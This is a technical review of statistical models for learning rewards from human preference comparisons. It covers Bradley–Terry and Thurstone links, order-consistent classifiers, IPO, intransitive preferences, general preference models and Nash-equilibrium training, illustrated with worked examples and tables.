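Sports statisticians have the same problem when a new team joins a league. They predict its strength from features such as its players or funding. In 1973 A. Springall published a version of Bradley–Terry in which the score is a weighted sum of such features. For a reward model, the features are the answer's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. A developer uses the 40,000 comparisons to estimate one function from embeddings to scores and can then apply it to any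 answer.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, a neural network trained in this way recovers the true gaps between rewards as the number of comparisons grows. However, the theorem guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. In the simplest case, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s is the smoothness of the true reward function and d is the length of the embedding. With s = 1 and d = 2,000, a million times more data would reduce this term by less than 1%, and the bound also contains logarithmic factors that grow with n. Reward models work with far less data than the bound would require, so their success must depend on something the theorem leaves out.

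In the proof, the bound on the error in the estimated gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who choose A. This factor is 4 when annotators split evenly and about 101 when 99% of them agree. This suggests that developers who want to learn the size of gaps should compare answers that are fairly close in quality.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

Sun and colleagues derive Bradley–Terry from three assumptions about annotators:

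1. Every answer to a prompt has a fixed true utility r.
2. An annotator judges each answer by its utility plus a personal bias b, and always picks the answer with the higher total.
3. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one.

Under the second assumption, an annotator chooses A over B when r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B), which is the same as b(B) − b(A) < r(A) − r(B). The probability that a standard logistic variable falls below t is σ(t). So

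P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model. All the randomness comes from which annotator happens to see the pair, and no individual annotator ever wavers. But Sun and colleagues point out that one can derive the same formula from fixed scores and a random comparison. A good fit therefore can't show whether annotators disagree with one another or with themselves.

The third assumption is consistent for three answers if each answer's bias independently follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread, because the difference between two such biases is logistic. The difference in bias between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but these two differences are not independent, because both include B's bias.

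If the bias differences follow a normal distribution with variance 1 instead, the same steps give

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is Thurstone's model of 1927. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic version won out because it fitted data better and was easier to work with, and the works they cite for this are about chess ratings.

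The choice between the two curves matters most when annotators are nearly unanimous. The table shows the score gap each curve implies for a given split among annotators, with Thurstone's scores rescaled so that both curves give a gap of 1 when 73% prefer the same response.

| Share choosing A | Gap under Bradley–Terry | Gap under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
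| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

When each pair has one label, the data give very little evidence about whether 99% or 99.9% of people would agree. The developer's choice of curve largely determines the size of the biggest score gaps, and training under a KL penalty turns those gaps into probabilities. If 99.9% of people prefer A, the starting model gives both answers equally often, and the KL penalty's weight β is 1, the trained model favours A by 999 to 1 under Bradley–Terry and by about 150 to 1 under Thurstone.

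The third assumption also requires annotators' biases to have the same spread on every prompt. Suppose that two answers to a factual question differ by 1 in utility, and so do two answers to a political question. If biases vary half as much as Bradley–Terry assumes on the factual question and twice as much on the political one, 88% of annotators will choose the better factual answer and 62% the better political one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give utility gaps of 2 and 0.5, although both true gaps are 1. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a more general form of Thurstone's model that allows for different spreads by giving each answer its own variance. But if each answer appears in only one comparison, a developer would have to predict both the variances and the scores from the embeddings.

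### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because developers use it to find good ones. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't have to be right. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that for any two answers, the one with the higher true score also gets the higher learned score. Any increasing function of the true score has this property, even if it stretches or squeezes the scale. Similarly, image classifiers are often overconfident, but people use them because the label is usually correct.

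To learn only the order of the answers, a developer needs a much weaker assumption about annotators. The probability that they pick the better answer must rise from 50% as the gap between the two answers' true scores widens from zero. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this. If most annotators would pick the better answer in every pair, the ordering that agrees with the most choices is the true one, whatever the exact curve linking the gap to the probability.

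That argument assumes unlimited data. Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for learned orderings that are slightly wrong, but it requires the ordering to agree with almost all of the annotations. When annotators mislabel 5% of pairs, the lowest error rate in their experiments, no ordering can be expected to agree with more than 95% of the labels. At best, their formula then guarantees that at least about 11% of pairs are in the right order, while a coin toss would get 50% right. The case for order consistency therefore has to rest on the unlimited-data argument and the experiments.

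One proposed alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, labels one answer "won" and the other "lost", and trains the classifier to predict the label from the answer and its prompt alone. An answer's score is the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning. Any standard classifier will work, including decision trees, whereas Bradley–Terry needs a model that scores both answers with the same weights and learns from the difference.

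The classifier estimates how often an answer would beat a randomly drawn opponent. If all the answers to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, a better answer wins more often, so the classifier's scores preserve the order of the true scores but not the gaps between them. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 10, each is equally likely to be drawn as the opponent, and an answer has a 50% chance against itself. The classifier's scores are then about −1.1, −0.4 and 1.6. The best answer already wins almost every match against the other two, so raising its true score would barely change its win rate.

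### Classifiers against Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They generated answers with the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which each have roughly 42,000 training prompts.

The researchers used existing reward models in place of human annotators. Each model chose its higher-scoring answer with probability σ(k × gap), where gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and k measures the annotator's reliability. At k = 0 the labels are random, and as k grows the errors disappear. Six values of k between 0.5 and 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. The researchers also varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, the way they chose pairs, and the random seed.

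They trained three kinds of reward model: a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier made of decision trees. To test each one, they generated 500 answers to every test prompt with the language model, used the trained reward model to select the best, and scored that answer with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

Classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry overall, and their results fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The main comparison used k = 1, towards the noisy end of the range, which favoured the classifiers. Human labels may well be that noisy. If all the disagreement comes from independent errors, even 77% agreement, the highest rate that Casper and colleagues cited, means that an annotator is wrong at least 13% of the time. If some of it reflects different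 values, this estimate does not apply.

The labels came from a logistic rule, so Bradley–Terry was the correct model in every run. It still performed worse than the classifiers when the labels were noisy, which suggests that order is easier to learn from limited data than probabilities are. The experiments cannot test whether human preferences fit a scalar, because the simulated annotator had a scalar reward by construction and the researchers used that same reward to judge the results. They also did not test what happens when people follow a different link function.

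Sun and colleagues also trained only small models on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B, which let them run thousands of variations on ordinary processors. In the standard design, developers train the whole language model as a reward model, and classifiers could compare differently with Bradley–Terry models there.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

A classifier scores one answer at a time, and Bradley–Terry can compare any two texts, so neither requires the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) had already contrasted answers across prompts during training, weighting each contrast by how similar the prompts were. Sun and colleagues' proposal concerns which pairs annotators should label.

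Sun and colleagues argue that two answers by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes when comparing them. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and that the prompts' average scores also have a standard deviation of 1. With k = 1, annotators label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly and 77.8% of pairs from different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing answers to different prompts never lowers average accuracy if two conditions hold. The first is that scores have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that is the same for every prompt, apart from shifting and stretching. The second is that annotators' accuracy rises ever more slowly as the gap between two scores widens.

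In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons selected better answers. The advantage was greatest when the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten and shrank when they paired the best with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps in quality about as small as those between the middle-ranked answers, so ordinary annotation projects probably have the same problem.

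It is less clear that people could do the task. A reward model can compare a poem with tax advice because it has already scored both. A person would first have to decide what "better" means when the two answers serve different purposes, and might have no view. The theorem assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, even when the prompts have nothing in common. Nobody can check this with simulated annotators, which compare answers to unrelated prompts the same way they compare answers to the same prompt.

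The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that developers should compare answers of similar quality. Labels are more reliable when the answers differ widely in quality, but they provide less information about the size of the difference, which is acceptable if a developer only wants to rank the answers.

### When the order is not enough

Sun and colleagues limit their claim to particular uses of the reward, such as choosing the best of several samples. Their experiments tested only that use, whereas training with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are.

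If the starting model gives three answers equally often and β = 1, training with scores of 0, 1 and 2 makes their probabilities proportional to e⁰, e¹ and e², or about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The best answer then appears 66.5% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the last term is about 22,000 and the best answer appears more than 99.9% of the time. Both sets of scores rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-500 selection would choose the same answer in both cases.

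Adjusting β can undo a uniform rescaling of the scores, but not a change in the relative size of the gaps between them. If a developer doubles every score, doubling β cancels the effect. But changing the scores from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 10) makes the best answer's lead over the middle one, in log-odds, nine times the middle one's lead over the worst, and that ratio is the same at any β.

Order consistency is therefore enough for best-of-N selection, and for training without a KL penalty if the aim is to find a single best answer. It is not enough for KL-regularised training, where the gaps between scores determine how often the model gives the second-best answer, so a developer who switches from Bradley–Terry to a classifier, or to any other order-consistent score, also changes the trained model's behaviour. Bradley–Terry's own gaps are only as trustworthy as its assumption that choices follow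 the logistic curve.

### Unanimous choices

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already shown that when everybody prefers answer A to answer B, no finite gap between the two scores fits the data. With an infinite gap, the best policy never gives answer B, whatever the weight β of the KL penalty.

Unanimous preferences may be rare in a whole population, but they occur often in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. If the developer asks only one person, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

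Azar and colleagues explain why standard RLHF suffers less from this problem than the theory suggests. Developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from fitting the data perfectly and keeps the gaps between scores finite. DPO has no reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection. Developers can stop DPO training early, but the result then depends on when they stop rather than on β.

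To find a remedy, Azar and colleagues wrote down a more general objective. A policy π maximises

the average of Ψ(P(y chosen over y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the policy's answer, y′ is an answer from a fixed comparison source, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This function has no upper limit. It gives the same credit for raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73% as for raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

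Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q, so the first improvement is worth 0.23 and the second 0.006. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer from the comparison source. It can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. IPO also doesn't assume that choice probabilities come from underlying scores.

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. For each comparison it uses the loss

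[log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β)]².

Each choice pulls the log-odds of the chosen answer towards a target 1/(2β) above their starting value. Suppose everyone prefers A and the starting model gives A and B equally often. With β = 0.5, the target is 1, and the trained model gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.3% of the time. The exact DPO solution would give A 100% of the time in both cases.

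The next table uses the two earlier sets of three answers. It shows how often the best answer appears after training with β = 1, if people choose according to Bradley–Terry and each of the three answers is used equally often as a comparison answer.

| True scores | Bradley–Terry reward | Classifier's log-odds | IPO's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 66.5% | 62.6% | 40.3% |
| 0, 1, 10 | over 99.9% | 82.8% | 45.1% |

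All three rewards rank the answers identically. IPO's rewards are smaller, so a developer would normally use a smaller β with it. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute values. Raising the top score from 2 to 10 almost eliminates the other answers under the Bradley–Terry reward but hardly changes the result under IPO. Which behaviour is better depends on whether a score of 10 reflects a real difference in quality or just a few annotators who happened to agree.

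IPO still maximises a scalar reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as ordinary RLHF in which the reward is the average win rate against the starting model. This average is also the Borda score, which matters when a developer combines the preferences of people who disagree.

Because the reward is a win rate, it depends on the opponents, meaning the answers that each answer is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If the opponents are drawn equally often from all three answers, B has an average win rate of 62% and A only 55%, because B beats C by so much. If a tenth of the opponents are C and the rest are split between A and B, A comes out slightly ahead. The highest-scoring answer can therefore change with how the developer collects the comparisons,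 even when people's preferences stay the same.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct the starting model. With β = 0.5, a model that starts out 20 times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one is still about seven times as likely to do so after reaching the target. One can reply that a KL penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's behaviour, and that a developer who wants larger corrections can lower β.

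*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Both could fall from 10% to 0.1% without changing the loss, while answers outside the dataset become more likely. When there are too few comparisons to link all the answers, many different policies minimise the loss, and some are far from the starting model. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on small artificial choice problems and not on language models, so their tests don't show how much this matters.

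### Unknown links and scores with a spread

The more recent *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tries to avoid choosing a curve in advance. It presents a method for learning from preferences when the link function is unknown, and warns that wrongly assuming Bradley–Terry could cause a substantial loss. It still assumes that preferences come from a reward, which makes it closer to Sun and colleagues than to Azar and colleagues.

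A more modest approach keeps the logistic curve and adjusts the training loss. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) deals with role-playing dialogue, where quality is subjective and labels are noisy. It changes the Bradley–Terry loss by adding a margin, the amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's, and adapts that margin to each comparison. This avoids treating every pair the same, but each answer still gets a single score.

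Other researchers replace that number with a probability distribution. The energy-based reward model learns the shape of the distribution from data, whereas Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fix it beforehand. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a fixed list of ratings and learns how probable each rating is for a given answer. The probability that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B:

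P(A chosen over B) = sum over ratings s of P(A is rated s) × P(B is rated below s).

If ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions that differ only in location, this idea reduces to Bradley–Terry. Without that restriction, it can represent more than a single score can. A broad distribution can reflect uncertainty in the model's rating, and one with two peaks can reflect disagreement among annotators. The distributions can also reproduce cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

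The paper also introduces a training method that uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality. Comparisons alone can't do this because they don't set a zero point for the ratings. With the labels, developers could reject a bad answer even if it was the best of a poor set.

The reported accuracy is good on average but uneven. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for a Bradley–Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters. However, on PPE-P, which measures agreement with human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.3%, while no version of the new model exceeded 65.3%. The models differ in size and base model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of predicting a distribution.

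Most training methods still need one number per answer, and the ordinal model supplies one. Suppose half of readers would rate a joke 9 and the other half 1, while everyone would rate a plain reply 5. The two distributions are very different, but training on the average rating gives both answers a reward of 5.

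## Testing whether preferences form a ranking

Every scalar reward ranks the answers to a prompt from worst to best, even if a developer changes the link function or keeps only the order of the scores. But people's choices may not form a ranking. For example, most annotators might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such a cycle breaks transitivity, and a reward model trained on it must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

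### What a score cannot represent

The proof takes two lines:

If a reward r gave the winner of each comparison the higher score, then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

The proof assumes only that the answer with the higher score wins more than half the time, so it covers Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and similar link functions. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward correctly predicts which of any two answers most people prefer.

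Predicting what share of people prefer one response to another is harder than predicting which one most people prefer. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry scores in each pair differ by 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the ranking still holds, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three percentages. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

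The number of cycles is a poor measure of how badly a score fits. *The Network HHD* (2020), a study of cyclic competition in tournaments, gives two examples. In one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time. This is a cycle, but a model that always gave the same answer would lose only 51% of the time even to its strongest rival. In the other, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 51% of the time. There is no cycle, but Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the first two results would predict that A beats C 99.99% of the time.

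### Where cycles come from

Kenneth May observed in 1954 that a person who judges options on several features can easily end up with cyclic preferences. For example, an annotator who ranks three answers on three qualities, and prefers whichever answer in a pair is better on at least two of them, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
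| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The annotator applies the same rule every time and makes no mistakes.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described another way preferences can fail to form a ranking, in which people ignore differences that seem too small to matter. An annotator might prefer the more accurate of two answers unless it is much longer. If A is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than C, the annotator picks A over B and B over C. But the difference in length between A and C may be large enough to matter, and then the annotator picks C over A.

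Groups can produce cycles even when each member has a consistent ranking. If the rows of the table are three annotators instead of three qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Such cycles are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described this paradox in the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the group then has no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority.

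Developers can sometimes tell from the percentages which kind of cycle they have. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so if everybody's ranking is consistent, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time, the total is 210, so at least 10% of the people must have circular preferences of their own. Serving each group its favourite answer would help with Condorcet's kind of cycle but not with these people, who have no favourite.

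Conflicting measures readily produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated six performance measures of language models, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters. It searched every set of three measures for three models that beat one another in a circle, and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A search this wide was likely to find some cycles, and it involved no human judgments. The result shows that the conflicts between measures needed for May's kind of cycle are common, but not that annotators combine measures by majority vote.

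### Evidence from human judgements

Little direct evidence shows that people's judgements of model answers form cycles. Ordinary preference data can rarely reveal a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three comparisons among the same answers and most answers appear in only one. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, although its votes compare whole models.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 of these votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. It fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, used the scores to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and measured the cyclic remainder in each set, which is the part the scores failed to explain. The real votes had a larger cyclic remainder than sampling noise would produce. The result held with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) and with a minimum of 200 (p = 0.008).

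The test detects departures from Bradley–Terry, so preferences that form a ranking but follow a different link function might also fail it. The votes also come from many people asking many different questions, which the paper names as a possible source of the cycles. If one model is better at code, another at poetry and a third at summaries, the models can beat one another in a cycle even though the answers to each prompt form a ranking. A reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so this cycle would not be a problem for it.

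An earlier analysis, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), used 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. It found a cycle among three weak models, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b, but its rankings otherwise mostly agreed with the Arena's Elo ratings.

In *TASTE* (2026), by contrast, professional designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 tests for cycles on each. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1% of the tests. The observed rate was at or below this level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. Factions with opposed tastes should have produced more cycles than chance, so the paper concludes that the designers had a weak common ranking and differed mostly through individual noise. But the designers judged one criterion at a time, which prevents cycles like May's. An annotator who judges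 only which answer is better overall has to combine the criteria, and so could still produce such cycles.

Noise alone can produce many apparent cycles. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) separates crowd judgements into a ranking and a cyclic part, and describes the cyclic part as mainly noise and outliers. Suppose an annotator has a clear ranking of three answers but picks the better one in each pair only 80% of the time. That reliability would match the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the annotator judges each pair once, the three judgements will form a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin.

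The same problem affects a theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The theorem shows that when three or more labellers rank many answers, a cycle is almost certain to appear somewhere, and the paper concludes that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. But the theorem assumes that every labeller's ranking is a random draw from Luce's model, which gives each answer a hidden strength. These strengths are a scalar reward, and they correctly predict which answer the majority prefers in a large enough population. The cycles appear because the panel is small, and adding labellers would remove them.

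The Arena analysis is stronger evidence than a count of cycles because it accounted for sampling noise. To settle whether preferences form a ranking in reward modelling, researchers would have to take small sets of answers to the same prompt and collect many human judgements of every pair in each set.

### Evidence from AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Researchers can have a model compare the same pair as often as they like, so they know far more about cycles in AI judgements than in human ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, also tests AI judges for transitivity. GPT-4o violated it 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%.

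*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether noise around a single ranking could explain such inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order of presentation and the labels of the options.

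The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C at least 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and every other model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores satisfy this condition. The language models violated it more than noise could explain in nearly every case, and the violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

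Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. For each comparison, their model draws one of several rankings at random, then either tosses a coin or applies the Bradley–Terry rule to that ranking's scores. Such mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single set of scores did. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one on the car dilemmas but 3.1 on jokes. One ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

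The researchers suggest that a language model may contain several coherent sets of values, absorbed from authors and annotators who disagreed. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about half-lives also needed the equivalent of 4.1 rankings, even though half-lives have a single correct order. Some of the rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing. Human answers to the car dilemmas needed about 2.6 rankings, but these came from many people, so they show disagreement between people and not cycles within one person's preferences. The study gives developers who train on AI judgements a reason to check for cycles, but it doesn't show whether human judgements contain any.

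### Modelling the comparison instead of the answer

A developer who suspects that preferences form cycles can train a model that reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer people will choose. Because the model doesn't score each answer separately, its predictions don't have to form a ranking. If it gives an answer a 70% chance of being chosen when that answer comes first, it should also give it 70% when it comes second, but a model that reads the answers in sequence may not. The developer can ensure this by running the model on both orders and averaging the probabilities it gives each answer.

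Comparing every pair of K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so 100 answers require 4,950, whereas a reward model needs only 100 scores.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, the general preference model. It reads each answer once and produces a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, A becomes the pair (a₁, a₂) and B becomes (b₁, b₂), and the score of the comparison is

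s(A, B) = λ × (a₂b₁ − a₁b₂),

where λ is a positive number that depends on the prompt. The predicted probability that people choose A is σ(s). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 100%, and an answer compared with itself gets 50%.

The model fixes the length of each pair of numbers at 1, so every answer is a point on a circle, and the score s is λ times the sine of the angle from B to A. An answer is more likely than not to beat any answer in the half-circle behind it. If three answers sit 120° apart and λ = 1, each beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or 70%, so the preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The full model uses several circles, each with its own λ, and adds up their scores.

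The researchers tested the model on cycles they had constructed. They took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided each comparison so that the preferences formed a cycle. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but it does not show that human data contain them.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a weakness in the circular design. Suppose three mediocre answers form a cycle and a fourth answer beats all of them. On a single circle, the three losers would have to lie in the half-circle behind the winner, where points always form a ranking and never a cycle. More circles make the combination possible, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle that can't be represented together with an answer that beats all its members. A general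 preference model may therefore fail to represent an answer that beats all the others.

Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score(A, B).

The cycle of 60%, 70% and 80% illustrates this split. The log-odds of the three wins are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and their average, 0.88, is the cyclic part, which favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. Subtracting it leaves differences that a reward can represent, with C 0.03 above B and 0.51 above A. Here the ranking explains much less of the choices than the cycle does.

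On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models pick the better answer, the combined model improved on both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 1.23% improvement with the small language model Gemma-2B-it, and they highlight the results on the part of the test that involves ties. A tie is not a cycle, so this supports the more flexible model but doesn't show that cycles were the reason for the improvement.

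### Training a model that no rival beats

A preference model with cycles doesn't tell the developer which answer to aim for, because each one loses to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed treating training as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer. For two policies π and π′,

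P(π beats π′) = the average of P(y beats y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

NLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the probability that its responses are preferred to those of the strongest rival policy, π′. The two policies are players in a game, and their chances of winning add up to 100%, so one can gain only if the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that such games have a solution, now called a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. Because the two players here are in the same position, both can use the same policy, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

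In the example cycle, A wins an average of 40% of its comparisons with the other two answers, while B and C each win 55%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B and C the same score, 0.41 above A. The table shows how five policies fare against a rival that always gives one answer.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
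| Always A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Always C | 80% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B and C equally often | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| A ⅓, B ½, C ⅙ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training on the fitted reward pushes the policy towards answering B and C equally often if the starting model favours neither and the KL penalty is weak. A rival that always answers B beats this policy 60% of the time. The equilibrium, in the last row, gives B three times as often as C, although their average win rates are the same, and gives A, the worst answer on average, a third of the time. Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's margin over B is 10 points, B's over C is 20 and C's over A is 30, so A, B and C get weights of 20, 30 and 10 out of 60.

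This mixture has two older names, which Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, because it assigns a probability to each option and no other such lottery beats it on average. Researchers who study "dueling bandits", where an algorithm learns by comparing two options at a time, call it the von Neumann winner, because von Neumann's theorem guarantees that it exists even when no single option beats all the others.

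If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives that answer every time. Choosing the answer with the highest average win rate can miss it, as in the earlier example from *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, where A was the Condorcet winner but B had the higher average.

Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that the equilibrium is then unique. It takes the form

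π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π*)/β).

This resembles the solution of standard RLHF, except that each answer's chance of beating the trained model replaces its reward. Unlike in IPO, the opponent is the model being trained, so this chance changes during training. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and β = 0.1, the equilibrium weights are about 24%, 48% and 28%. They approach ⅓, ½ and ⅙ as β shrinks toward 0.

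### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

A model can play against itself, so developers don't need to train two. In a version that Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model compares them with one another. Each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

Always switching to the best reply to the current model would fail when there is a cycle. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training would go round forever. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, set out the usual remedy, which they apply to image generators:

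1. Draw outputs from the current model and estimate how often each would beat the model's other outputs.
2. Raise the probability of outputs that win often and lower that of outputs that win rarely.
3. Penalise movement away from both the current model and the starting model, so that each step stays small.
4. Repeat with the updated model as the new opponent.

Even gradual methods can fail to converge. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a rock-paper-scissors example where repeated rounds of an IPO-style method make the model oscillate around the equilibrium. Training is more stable when fewer of the comparison answers come from the current model, or when the model is kept closer to a fixed reference.

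In a long task, the number of possible strategies grows very quickly. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are more than a million ways to choose one action per situation. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a program with 51 variables can find the equilibrium. Their result requires preferences that compare individual steps, so it does not cover annotators who judge only whole conversations.

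### Results from 2026

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain for a general preference model. Its method draws eight answers to each prompt and compares them using a model with three circles. On each circle, it averages an answer's score against the other seven, then rescales the results so that no circle dominates just because its numbers are larger. The weighted sum of these results determines which answers training makes more likely. If the differences between answers start to concentrate on one circle, a controller reduces that circle's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

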